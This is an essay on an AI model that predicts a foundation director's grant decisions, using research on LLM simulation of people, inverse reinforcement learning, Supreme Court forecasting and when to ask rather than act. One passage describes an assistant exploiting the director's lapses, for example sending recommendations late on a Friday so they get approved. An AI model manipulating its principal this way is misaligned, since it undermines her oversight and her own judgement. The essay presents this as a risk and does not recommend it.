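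Language models reproduce the judgments of groups better than those of individuals. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used language models to repeat three published studies of lay people's legal judgments, in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Law textbooks teach that carelessness is mainly a matter of costs and benefits. In the original study, people's judgments depended more on whether someone had behaved as others do, and so did the models' judgments. The models also rated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair, as lay people do.

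The models' training text explains why this result differs from Posner's strict formalist. Ordinary people discuss fairness and blame in public all the time, while judges seldom write about sympathy. Arbel also found that the models were better at identifying which factors mattered to people than at judging how much each one mattered. That would be a serious weakness in an assistant, because two directors can care about the same things and still weigh them differently.

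*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, compared demographic labels with individual history. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave a language model one person's transcript at a time, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, as that person would. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The model matched the participants' answers about 69% of the time, or 0.85 times the rate at which they matched themselves. Models that received only demographic descriptions scored 0.71 on the same scale.

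The division is useful because nobody should expect an assistant to predict a person better than she predicts herself. But it can also make a modest forecast sound impressive. The model here still got roughly three answers in ten wrong.

Later work on "digital twins", models given hundreds of a person's earlier survey answers, was less encouraging. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared twins with the people they modelled in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. Detailed personal histories helped the models rank people relative to one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers. New questions in unfamiliar settings resemble novel cases more closely than a standard opinion survey does, so these results may be a better guide to how well an assistant would predict a person's decisions.

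The same choice between labels and history arises in medicine. The patient preference predictor, as originally proposed, would estimate what an incapacitated patient wants from what similar patients say they want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and past treatment decisions. They argued that it was feasible but did not build or test one. It would face a severe form of the difficulty seen in the surveys, because someone's emails and earlier consent to a hip operation may be of very little use in predicting whether she would want to stay on a ventilator.

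In these studies, a person's history seems to work better than labels, but by less than its extra detail would suggest. The evidence also comes mostly from opinions in surveys, whereas a director's past grants are at least the same kind of decision as her next one.

### Testing the foundation's assistant

Overall accuracy on new requests will not show whether an assistant is following the director's decisions or reacting to the facts of whatever cases the search happens to retrieve. To find out, the foundation can run her last 50 requests through the assistant under five conditions, using only earlier decisions as past cases:

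| What the model sees besides the rules and the request | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No past cases | Starting point |
| The three most similar cases, with her decisions | Normal operation |
| The same three cases, with her decisions reversed | Effect of the decisions |
| Three clearly stronger cases, decisions hidden | Effect of the facts |
| Three clearly weaker cases, decisions hidden | Effect of the facts |

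Accuracy should be higher in the second row than in the first; otherwise, retrieval isn't helping. Reversing the past decisions should change the assistant's answer often when the past cases closely resemble the request and seldom when they don't. The approval rate should be about the same in the last two rows. If it is much lower when requests appear alongside stronger cases, the assistant has the fault that Yao and colleagues found, and the foundation could try retrieving a mixture of strong and weak cases and then test it again.

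The model should make each decision several times, because it can give different answers to the same prompt. Each run should start in a new session, as Arbel's did, because a model that has seen two versions of a case may adjust its answers so that they look consistent. Six runs of 50 requests under five conditions come to 1,500 decisions, a small job for a language model.

The foundation would need to separate the results for borderline requests from those for clear ones. If ten of the 50 requests are borderline, and reversing the decisions moves approval by 40 points on those and not at all on the rest, the average change is only eight points, which is easy to overlook. The borderline requests are those that the model sometimes approves and sometimes refuses in the first condition. Which requests are borderline depends on the model. Of the 65 requests that Yao and colleagues chose because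 DeepSeek gave mixed answers to them, only 14 were similarly close for GPT-5.6 Luna. The foundation would therefore have to identify the borderline requests again whenever it changed models.

A request borderline for the model may be easy for the director, and vice versa. She could help by deciding 20 old requests again, including some she remembers as difficult, without looking at her earlier answers. If she makes the same decision on 16 and the assistant matches her original decision on 14, it is doing nearly as well as she does, and the remaining errors may not be worth trying to fix.

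Another test would use Spamann and Klöhn's design. The foundation could write two versions of a few requests. The versions would match in everything the rules mention, but only one would include a moving personal story. The director and the assistant would each decide some requests with the story and some without, but never both versions of the same request. If the story affects her decisions but not the assistant's, someone should check whether the stored summaries of past requests include the applicants' stories.

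## Telling a principal's values apart from their decisions

An assistant could pass all of those tests and still be wrong about what the director values. Suppose that before the rural clinic applied, there had been twelve late requests that promised a strong benefit to a community. She approved all twelve, and the chair of the foundation's board had sponsored every one. She may value community benefit above punctuality, or she may defer to the chair.

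If each of these approvals has a probability of 0.95 under both explanations, the whole run of twelve has a probability of 0.95¹², or 0.54, under both, so the decisions don't favour either explanation. A hundred more like them wouldn't help. As long as the chair keeps sponsoring the late requests, an assistant with the wrong explanation will forecast as well as one with the right one. Their forecasts will differ only when a late, beneficial request arrives without the chair's support.

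The clinic's request was one of these, and she refused it. If she values benefit above punctuality, there was only a 0.05 probability that she would refuse. If she defers to the chair, she should treat an unsponsored late request like any other late request, and she refuses about three-quarters of those. The refusal is therefore about 15 times as likely if she defers to the chair (0.75 / 0.05).

But she read the file late on a Friday. Suppose she was so tired by then that she turned down 40% of the requests she would otherwise approve. The two probabilities of refusal become 0.43 and 0.85, and the refusal favours deference by only two to one. How much the assistant can learn about her values from the decision depends on how often she makes mistakes, which it also has to infer from her decisions.

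### Many values, one set of decisions

Computer scientists study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and learns to act so as to earn a high total. In the inverse problem, the program observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

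Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that the inverse problem has many solutions, even when the person never makes a mistake. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences unchanged. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can remove the rest by watching a perfectly rational person act in a wide enough range of circumstances. The puzzle about the chair is of this kind, and a few unsponsored requests would help a lot in solving it.

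Real people make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this makes the problem much worse. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and lapses. The behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation, so

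*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer can learn π but never sees *p* or *R* separately. For any reward function whatever, some planner would turn it into the observed policy. Applied to the director, all of these accounts produce the same decisions:

| What she values | How she turns her values into decisions |
|---|---|
| Access to services and fair treatment | Sensibly, with lapses when she is tired |
| Nothing | By a fixed list of responses that ignores her values |
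| Doing exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Avoiding exactly what she does | By choosing the worst option every time |
| The opposite of access and fair treatment | By pursuing the opposite of her values, with the usual lapses |

More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Only the first account is believable, but a preference for simple explanations can't favor it by much over the other three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the director's decisions is 10,000 characters long. Any account of her can be turned into such a program by adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", so no account can be much shorter than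 10,000 characters. The second, third and fourth accounts are close to that minimum, because each consists of the 10,000-character program plus a line or two, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does".

The sensible account probably needs more detail, because it has to specify which decisions were lapses and how large they were, and her behaviour alone doesn't settle that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's values would have to state the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle concerning gambles. Respondents disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their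 minds after hearing an argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange accounts are among the shortest in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and support this with arguments like those above. The last row of the table doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish the director's values from their exact opposite.

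An assistant that only imitates her doesn't need to choose between these accounts, since they all predict the same decisions. The choice matters when the assistant does something she couldn't do herself, such as searching the whole country for projects to fund. An assistant that accepted the first account would look for villages without clinics, and one that accepted the last would avoid them.

### Assumptions, variety and questions

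People infer one another's values every day, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes others make, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. An assistant also needs such assumptions to infer a principal's values from their decisions.

The commonest is that people choose better options more often but not always. If *u* is how much better approving a request is than refusing it, by the director's values, and β is how reliably she acts on her values, then the chance that she approves is

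1 / (1 + e^(−β*u*)).

A positive β rules out the possibility that she pursues the opposite of what she wants. But an approval rate of 88% implies only that β*u* is about 2. She might care a good deal and be erratic (*u* = 2, β = 1), or care slightly and be very consistent (*u* = 0.5, β = 4).

The assumption also treats mistakes as random. If tiredness makes the director refuse requests every Friday, the model will infer that she dislikes whatever tends to arrive on Fridays. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues addressed this by including specific biases in the model, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimating them together with the person's preferences. This method only handles biases that the modeler has thought to include.

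Once we assume a form for the errors, varied situations become much more useful. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that if a person's choices are noisy in a known way, their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines their reward function up to a constant. But in 2024 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even a slightly wrong model of how someone behaves can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

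The assistant could also ask the director whether she was deferring to the chair. Her answer is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires a further assumption that she knows her motives and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. Still, the assumption that she usually means what she says is much easier to defend than a complete theory of her mistakes, and it would be enough to rule out most of the entries in the table.

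### When a judge follows a precedent she dislikes

A justice who votes to follow a precedent may like the policy it supports, or may feel a legal duty to follow it whatever she thinks of the policy. She may also be deferring to colleagues, or giving way now to gain something later. If she already agrees with the precedent, we can't tell from her vote which of these motives she had. Judge Jerome Frank observed in 1955 that *stare decisis*, the doctrine of standing by earlier decisions, has "no bite" when a court merely follows a precedent it considers correct. Howard and Segal (2002), in *An Original Look at Originalism*, adopt this standard and count a precedent as influencing a judge only if it leads her to a result she would not otherwise have reached.

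Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth built a test on this idea in 1996. They looked for justices who had dissented from a landmark decision and checked how those justices voted in later cases on the same issue. A dissent shows that the justice disagreed with the precedent, so a later vote to follow it suggests duty, or at least something other than agreement. Potter Stewart, for example, dissented in 1965 when the Court recognized a married couple's right to use contraceptives, but eight years later, in *Roe v. Wade*, he wrote that he now accepted that decision.

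Switches like Stewart's were rare. Rosenberg reports in *Justice's Illusion* that justices kept to their original view in 90.8% of the 346 later votes Segal and Spaeth examined, and followed the precedent in the other 9.2%, about 32 votes. Every justice except Stewart and Lewis Powell kept to their original view more than 80% of the time. Even Stewart and Powell may have switched less out of a general respect for precedent than because of particular decisions. All five of Powell's switches concerned one case, as did three of Stewart's six.

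Spaeth and Segal later extended the test to the Court's whole history in *Majority Rule or Minority Will*. They concluded that precedent hardly ever influences the justices, apart from a slight effect in the least prominent cases.

Knight and Epstein (1996), in *The Norm of Stare Decisis*, objected that precedent could constrain justices without changing which side they vote for. In their account, a justice moderates the rule she would like to establish because she knows others expect her to respect precedent. Evidence of this would appear in the opinions and private discussions, where justices do often appeal to precedent, rather than in a count of votes.

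The test also assumes that a dissent reveals a policy preference. A justice might dissent because she thinks the majority misread the Constitution, and keep dissenting in later cases because she thinks her duty is to the Constitution rather than to a mistaken precedent. Segal and Spaeth would count that as following her own preference. Their figure is good evidence that dissenters seldom follow landmark precedents they opposed, but much weaker evidence that they don't care about law. Justices may also have their strongest convictions in landmark cases, so the figure could understate the effect of precedent in ordinary ones.

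Judges on lower courts behave quite differently. Howard and Segal note that appeals-court judges who dissent from a ruling of their full court overwhelmingly follow it afterwards. The difference probably arises because Supreme Court justices can act on disagreements that lower-court judges must put aside, not because judges lose their respect for precedent when promoted. If so, a judge's record on either court doesn't show how much the judge values precedent for its own sake.

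Later studies of opinions found that precedent had more influence. Spriggs and Hansford, in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent*, listed the 10,842 precedents that lawyers had cited in the 182 cases of two terms in the 1990s. The Court was more likely to rely on a precedent that was ideologically close to the majority, but also on one that was legally relevant or that earlier opinions had followed. A purely ideological account wouldn't predict the effect of earlier opinions, but Spriggs and Hansford explain it by assuming that justices want their policies to succeed and cite well-established precedents to make their opinions more persuasive. A justice who sincerely felt a duty to follow precedent would cite much the same cases, so the finding improves forecasts of what the Court will write but doesn't show the justices' motives.

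A justice's stated philosophy doesn't settle what they value either. Howard and Segal examined eight terms of cases in which lawyers had argued from the text of a law or what its authors intended. These arguments had little effect on votes, even those of justices with a reputation for taking them seriously. A justice typically accepted them from liberal parties or from conservative ones, but not from both. Howard and Segal also note that Felix Frankfurter persuaded scholars he believed in judicial restraint by writing about it in the cases where he chose to be restrained. They find Hugo Black's vote to uphold Connecticut's ban on contraceptives more convincing, because they can't imagine that he liked the law.

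An assistant can apply the same principle to the director's notes. "Same deadline for everyone" is weak evidence of her values if she wrote it when refusing an applicant she distrusted anyway. It would be much stronger evidence if she wrote it when refusing a charity she had hoped to fund.

### When the vote decides the case

Strategic voting makes a single justice's record even harder to interpret, because her votes may depend on what her colleagues do. In *Politics from the Bench*, Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022) looked for strategic voting in about 76,000 votes cast since the 1940s. They compared pivotal votes, where the other side would have won if the justice had switched, with non-pivotal ones. In a five-to-four decision, only the five majority votes are pivotal.

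Overall, the justices whom newspapers had described as most conservative voted in the conservative direction 33 percentage points more often than those described as most liberal. The gap was 28 points wider when votes were pivotal. Much of that difference arises because votes are pivotal only in close cases, which tend to divide the Court politically. When Clark and colleagues compared each justice's pivotal votes with her other votes in similarly close cases, the gap widened by only 6.4 points, with a standard error of 3.1. Luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. The 6.4-point difference disappeared when they repeated the analysis as though the Court needed six votes to reverse, which suggests that it depends on the vote actually deciding the case.

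The effect came mainly from votes that determined whether the Court would set a precedent, not just which party won. Clark and colleagues suggest that a justice follows the law as she reads it when her vote won't change anything, but also considers how she would like the law to develop when her vote is decisive. If so, two votes that look inconsistent can come from the same values.

The researchers also note that some plausible set of preferences will fit any collection of votes, however the justices really decided. So to learn about motives, they had to find situations in which different motives predict different votes. The twelve sponsored requests include no such situation. If the director sometimes learned of the chair's support only after making up her mind, those decisions would be especially useful, because she couldn't have been deferring to the chair.

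### Predicting a decision and making one

In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, told an audience of law students that by "the law" he meant predictions of what the courts will do. He advised them to look at it as a bad man would, who cares about staying out of prison but not about right and wrong. This view is useful to a lawyer advising a client, and it would make Stiglitz's vote-forecasting model a kind of legal expert.

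The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge deciding a case treats the law as a reason to decide one way, and as a standard by which others may criticize her if she doesn't. She isn't trying to predict what she will do. If the law were only a prediction of her decision, her decision could never be legally wrong.

Hart compared two ways of looking at a traffic light. An observer who only records behaviour will learn that cars usually stop when the light turns red. A driver treats the red light as a reason to stop. Both may forecast the traffic equally well, but when a car runs the red light, the observer has made a wrong prediction, while the driver has seen someone break a rule.

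An assistant that forecasts while the director decides is like Holmes's lawyer. Once it decides requests itself, it is closer to Hart's judge, and it can no longer find its mistakes by waiting to see what she decides. If the foundation files the assistant's decisions as hers, the assistant will later treat its own guesses as evidence about her. It needs a standard for deciding well that isn't just a forecast, and the obvious candidates are what she does and what she thinks she ought to do.

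One reason to copy a principal's decisions, lapses included, is that she hired the assistant to apply her judgement, and each "correction" may substitute its own. The assistant may also be unable to tell a lapse from a value. The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment who favoured a sympathetic defendant may have been biased, or they may have believed in mercy. An assistant that removed every departure from the written rules would remove the mercy along with the bias. Copying is also easier to check, because the assistant's prediction can be compared with her next decision.

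But she would disown some of her decisions herself. She didn't choose to be tired on Fridays, and she may have wanted an assistant partly so that applicants wouldn't suffer for it. Copying those decisions could also make the fault more common. If she reads a tenth of her requests on Friday afternoons and an assistant learns from them that small errors on a form justify refusal, it may apply that lesson to requests on any day.

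The second case seems stronger for lapses that she would recognize without persuasion, such as the clinic she would have approved on Monday. It is weak when the assistant has to argue her into agreeing that she made a mistake, since Slovic and Tversky's participants also changed their minds under argument. An assistant with a theory of her errors could also exploit them. Armstrong and Mindermann use their framework to describe an AI system that steers people into situations where they act badly by their own standards. For example, an assistant could get its recommendations approved by sending them to her late on a Friday.

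### Who decides when principles conflict

The foundation might try to avoid all this by writing down the director's considered standards and telling the assistant to follow them. AI companies do something similar when they train models on people's choices between two responses, or on a list of principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined how much such a list leaves to the judgment of whoever applies it.

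One study used two public collections of human choices between AI responses and a list of 21 principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

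Only the conflicts show how an annotator ranks the principles, for the same reason that only unwelcome precedents show a judge's respect for precedent. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight *w*, much like a chess rating, so that the chance that an annotator sides with principle *c* over principle *d* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*_c − *w*_d))).

A principle weighted one point higher than another wins about 73% of the time. In the first collection, on harmlessness, human annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave little weight to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top.

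The table covers that collection. Its last column gives the share of pairs of principles that an annotator ranks in the opposite order from the humans. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. The reward models were trained on the human choices to score responses, and the researchers used those scores to train the two fine-tuned language models.

| Annotator | Chose against the principles when none conflicted | Pairs ranked differently from humans |
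|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.9% | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 9.1% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |

The reward models learned the human ranking fairly well, but training on their scores brought neither language model closer to it. Before that training, Llama differed from the humans on 69.0% of pairs and Mistral on 39.1%. Both language models are small by current standards, and newer ones may learn more from the same scores. Even if one component of an assistant scores requests as the director would, the model making the decisions may not have her priorities.

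Buyl and colleagues call an annotator's choice arbitrary when it goes against principles that don't conflict, which may be unfair. The 21 principles came from another project, so the annotators hadn't agreed to follow them and may have cared about something the list leaves out. GPT-4o could also have misjudged which response a principle favoured, and its near-perfect score mostly shows that it agrees with itself. The 28.9% therefore mixes human error, GPT-4o's errors and values missing from the list, and we can't separate them using the choices alone.

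Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that no list of principles could remove the need for judgement. Even a clear principle may not specify which facts of a case matter or how much it should weigh against another principle. "Basic services come before the arts" doesn't settle whether a theatre that doubles as the village's flood shelter is a basic service. Someone has to decide, and a record of only the final choice won't show how they did it. Ranking values from the director's precedents has the same problem.

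In many datasets, a model chooses between two finished responses. In use, it writes its own, and it may ask a question, refuse or give a tentative answer when neither finished response did. Razeghi shows that the difference between the two sets of responses limits how far the failure rate in use can be from the rate in the test. Suppose an assistant makes the wrong choice in 2% of tests with prepared letters to applicants, but 30% of the letters it writes itself are of kinds the tests never included. If the rest match the tests, its failure rate in use could be as high as 31%. The foundation should therefore test the assistant on whole requests and read what it writes, including any questions it asks. It should also keep the assistant's reasons for putting one principle ahead of another so that the director can correct them.

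## Deciding when to act on a prediction and when to ask

Even a well-tested assistant will be wrong about some requests. It will do less harm if it can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong, ask the director about those, and decide the rest itself. Stiglitz provides some evidence on how feasible this is. His model predicted 74% of votes correctly in October Term 2024, but its accuracy varied widely by type of case.

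### Where forecasts of the Court fail

| How the justices divided | Cases | Votes correct, model | Outcomes correct, model | Outcomes correct, FantasySCOTUS crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| 5–4 | 8 | 68% | 75% | 75% |

The model predicted votes best in cases that split the Court six to three, many of which divided the conservatives from the liberals. Kirill Muzyka, the FantasySCOTUS winner, told The Volokh Conspiracy that justices often hold strong positions on such cases before oral argument. He doubted that the argument in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a dispute about religious objections to LGBT-themed lessons, had much influence on anyone.

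The model and the human crowd both did worst on seven-to-two decisions, which suggests that those cases were hard to predict, though there were only ten of them.

Unlike the vote margin, the subject of a case is known before the Court decides, so it can serve as a warning that a prediction may be wrong. The model correctly predicted 11 of 12 outcomes in cases about judicial power but only 6 of 10 in criminal procedure. Without the criminal-procedure cases, its accuracy on outcomes would have been 87% instead of 82%.

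The importance of a case was a poor predictor of the model's mistakes. The Court tends to release its most controversial decisions in June, and the model got 90% of June outcomes right, compared with about two-thirds from March to May. Similarly, a grant's size affects how much a mistake would cost the foundation but may have little to do with how likely a mistake is.

When the model got an outcome wrong, it had usually predicted a reversal. It missed eight of the term's 15 affirmances but only two of its 41 reversals. Stiglitz reports that it predicted just one of six unanimous affirmances, but his table implies only three wrong outcomes among all the unanimous decisions, so one of the figures must be wrong. He attributes the missed affirmances to the model falling back on the base rate when it finds little useful evidence in a case.

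Forecasting a reversal can be sensible even when the evidence in a case favors affirming. If justices vote to reverse 65% of the time, the odds of reversal are 1.86 to 1 before the model uses any evidence from the case. Suppose that evidence is 1.5 times as likely if the justice is going to affirm as it is if the justice is going to reverse. The odds fall to 1.24 to 1, a 55% chance of reversal, so the forecast is still "reverse".

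A forecast of "reverse" may rest on strong evidence or on almost none, and adding a probability only partly shows which. If the foundation's assistant gives a request a 0.65 chance of approval, the file may contain nothing informative, or it may contain strong reasons on both sides. The assistant should look for more facts in the first case, and it probably needs the director's judgement in the second.

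### When two habits conflict

Two of the model's errors involved justices whose past votes supported opposite predictions.

Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he told the people collecting its debts that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. A jury convicted him under a law against making "any false statement" to influence a federal bank regulator. His statement was misleading but arguably true. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with him, partly because Congress had written only "false" in this law but "false or misleading" in many others.

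As noted earlier, Stiglitz thinks that in this case the model overrated Alito's and Thomas's scepticism about defendants and underrated their attachment to the wording of statutes.

He suggests the reverse for *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Texas had required certain websites with sexually explicit material to check that visitors were at least 18. SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* reports that the Court upheld the law six to three, in an opinion that Thomas wrote and Alito joined. The model had predicted that both would vote to reverse, that is, against the law. Conservative justices have often used the First Amendment to reject regulation in recent years, and the model may have given that pattern too much weight in a case where conservatives favoured the regulation.

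These explanations came after the decisions, and someone could probably find a similar one for any vote the model got wrong. Stiglitz didn't test them, for example by making the defendant in *Thompson* more sympathetic and running the model again. But they illustrate a limit on what a record can show. Suppose a justice has voted against the defendant in 18 of 20 criminal cases that didn't depend on a statute's wording. She has also followed the literal wording in 18 of 20 cases without a criminal defendant. In a new criminal case, the literal wording favours the defendant. Her record in criminal cases implies a 90% chance that she will vote against him, while her record on wording implies a 90% chance that she will vote for him. A hundred more cases of either kind would give stronger evidence of that habit, but wouldn't show which habit prevails when the two conflict.

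The foundation's assistant faces the same problem when a private company asks for money to run a clinic van between villages. The director has approved almost every request for health care and refused almost every request from a business, but no business has asked her to pay for health care before.

### Predicting the winner without the decision

*Chatrie v. United States* shows how much a correct forecast can leave out. Police investigating a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia got a warrant for Google's records of phones that had been within 150 metres of the bank. Google first supplied anonymous data covering an hour, then more data on a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. The warrant let the police narrow the list without going back to a magistrate.

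After oral argument in April 2026, the Associated Press expected the government to do well. Its report, carried by Newsday (2026), suggested that the Court might not even decide whether the police had carried out a search. Dwyer (2026), in *Supreme Court grapples with limits to 'geofence warrants' over privacy concerns*, also thought many justices seemed sympathetic to the government. CyberScoop's *Supreme Court justices skeptically question both sides in geofence surveillance case* (2026) was more cautious and called prediction from justices' questions "famously fraught".

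The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) gave three legal AI products the same written arguments, transcript and prompt for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), and published their forecasts 12 days before the ruling. All three correctly predicted that Chatrie would win, even though 14 of the 15 appeals-court judges had voted against him. Two products predicted that Kavanaugh and Barrett would dissent, and the third predicted that both would join the majority. Chatrie won six to three, with Kavanaugh in the majority and Barrett in dissent, so each product got eight of the nine votes right.

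They did less well at predicting what the Court would decide. Their forecasts suggested the Court would rule that judges must supervise the later steps, when the police narrow the list. The Court held only that the police had carried out a search when they obtained the data, and left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made that search lawful. The Associated Press had thought the justices might instead approve the warrants without deciding whether there had been a search.

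*Thompson* has the same complication. Instead of clearing him, the justices told the appeals court to consider whether a jury could find his statement false in context. In both cases "reverse" was the right forecast but would have been a poor basis for drafting the Court's order. Likewise, the assistant might correctly predict that the director would fund the clinic van but not that she would offer six months of money instead of three years. Sometimes it should ask her about the terms even when it is confident she would say yes.

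The products' agreement is weak evidence that any of them is reliable, because they all used the same documents and instructions. The same is true of the journalists' agreement, since they had all heard the same argument. If an assistant runs one model six times and gets six approvals, it has learned that the model is consistent, but much less about the director.

### Why past cases can mislead

A principal's record is not a random sample of the decisions she might have to make. In court, for example, the parties settle some disputes before a judge can decide them. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle when one side is very likely to win, because both sides save the cost of a trial. The disputes that reach a judge should therefore be close. The Supreme Court then selects further, preferring cases it may want to reverse.

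Stiglitz finds support for this in his model's forecasts. The predicted chances of reversal cluster somewhat above one half and average about 0.65. Very few cases look hopeless for either side. Criminal cases have the lowest average, 0.54, perhaps because a defendant facing prison will try an argument that a company would abandon.

But a forecaster with little information would produce much the same pattern. Someone who knew only the base rate would give every case the same middling chance of reversal, even if half the cases were certain to be reversed. The forecasts are consistent with Priest and Klein's theory, but they don't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the cases and how much from the model.

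Still, the justices' record contains many decisions near the boundary, where a forecaster most needs evidence, while the director's may contain few. Suppose 160 of her 200 requests were routine and 40 were unusual. The assistant's 158 correct forecasts might be for 136 of the routine requests (85%) and 22 of the unusual ones (55%). If her staff take over the routine requests, the assistant's accuracy will fall from 79% to 55%, even though neither it nor the director has changed.

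Some requests may never have reached the director. If a junior colleague has always turned away applicants without audited accounts, the record of her decisions contains no evidence of what she thinks about such applicants. When the colleague leaves, their applications will start to arrive, and the assistant may treat them like applications with audited accounts.

Her priorities and the foundation's finances can also change, which makes some of her older decisions poor evidence.

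### Signs that a request is novel

An assistant can look for several warning signs before it acts. The clinic van has most of them.

| Sign | What the assistant can check | Clinic van |
|---|---|---|
| No close precedent | Whether the nearest past request is much less similar than usual | The nearest request came from a charity with a permanent clinic |
| Conflicting precedents | Whether similar requests had different results | She approved clinics and refused businesses |
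| Untested conflict | Whether factors on opposite sides have ever appeared together | No past request combined health care with private profit |
| Disagreement about values | Whether plausible accounts of her values give different forecasts | "Access to care comes first" implies approval; "our money is for charities" implies refusal |
| Outdated reasons | Whether the facts behind her earlier reasons still hold | Her notes on clinics assume that no other funder would pay |

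The disagreement about values may be the most useful sign of when to ask, because it can appear even when the search finds close precedents and the model's confidence is high. It also helps in choosing the question, since the director's answer about the van would favour one account over the other.

The foundation should test the signs before relying on them. It could have the assistant look for them in each of the 200 old requests, using only decisions made before that request, and then compare the assistant's error rates on requests with and without the signs. Suppose the signs appear in exactly the 40 unusual requests. The assistant was wrong about 18 of those (45%) and 24 of the other 160 (15%), so the signs would be useful. If the two rates were about the same, the signs would prompt questions without showing where the assistant was more likely to be wrong.

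### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong decision costs the foundation 10 and a question costs 1, in whatever units the director uses for money, time and trouble. If the assistant's chance of being right is *p*, acting costs an average of 10(1 − *p*). Acting is at least as good as asking when

10(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, or *p* ≥ 0.9.

In general, the assistant should act only when its chance of being right is at least

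1 − (cost of a question / cost of a wrong decision).

Stiglitz's model predicts judges' votes with an accuracy of 0.74. At that accuracy, acting on a prediction leads to an average loss of 2.6, more than two and a half times the loss from asking.

The assistant with four levels of confidence, described earlier, was 79% accurate and perfectly calibrated. It gave 100 of the 200 requests a 0.9 or 0.1 chance of approval and predicted 90 of those correctly, compared with only 68 of the other 100. The table shows the total loss under each of three ways of using it.

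| Policy | A wrong decision costs 10 | A wrong decision costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every request | 420 | 210 |
| Ask about every request | 200 | 200 |
| Act on the 100 confident forecasts and ask about the rest | 200 | 150 |

When the penalty for a mistake is 10, this assistant doesn't help the director, however she uses it. She benefits from letting it handle half the requests when the penalty is 5. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this, because a question never counts as a correct forecast and a guess sometimes does. The foundation should compare assistants by their total penalty for mistakes and questions.

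One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. A wrong approval might do 10 units of harm because the money is gone, and a wrong refusal only 4 because the applicant can ask for another look. If asking the principal counts as 1 unit, the assistant should approve on its own only if it is at least 90% sure, but it can refuse at 75%.

Asking can also lead to mistakes. If the director would later regret 5% of her answers, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.5, and the threshold for acting on a prediction falls to 0.85. Her rate of regretted answers will probably rise if the assistant sends her thirty questions in one afternoon.

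Asking is more worthwhile when one answer can settle several requests. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure how she would treat the van and expects three more requests that raise exactly the same issue. For the van alone, acting has an expected loss of 0.5 and asking has a loss of 1, so the assistant should act under the simple rule. But if it has misunderstood her, it will get all four requests wrong. Acting on all four has an expected loss of 2, while asking once still has a loss of 1, so asking is better.

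### When the stated confidence is wrong

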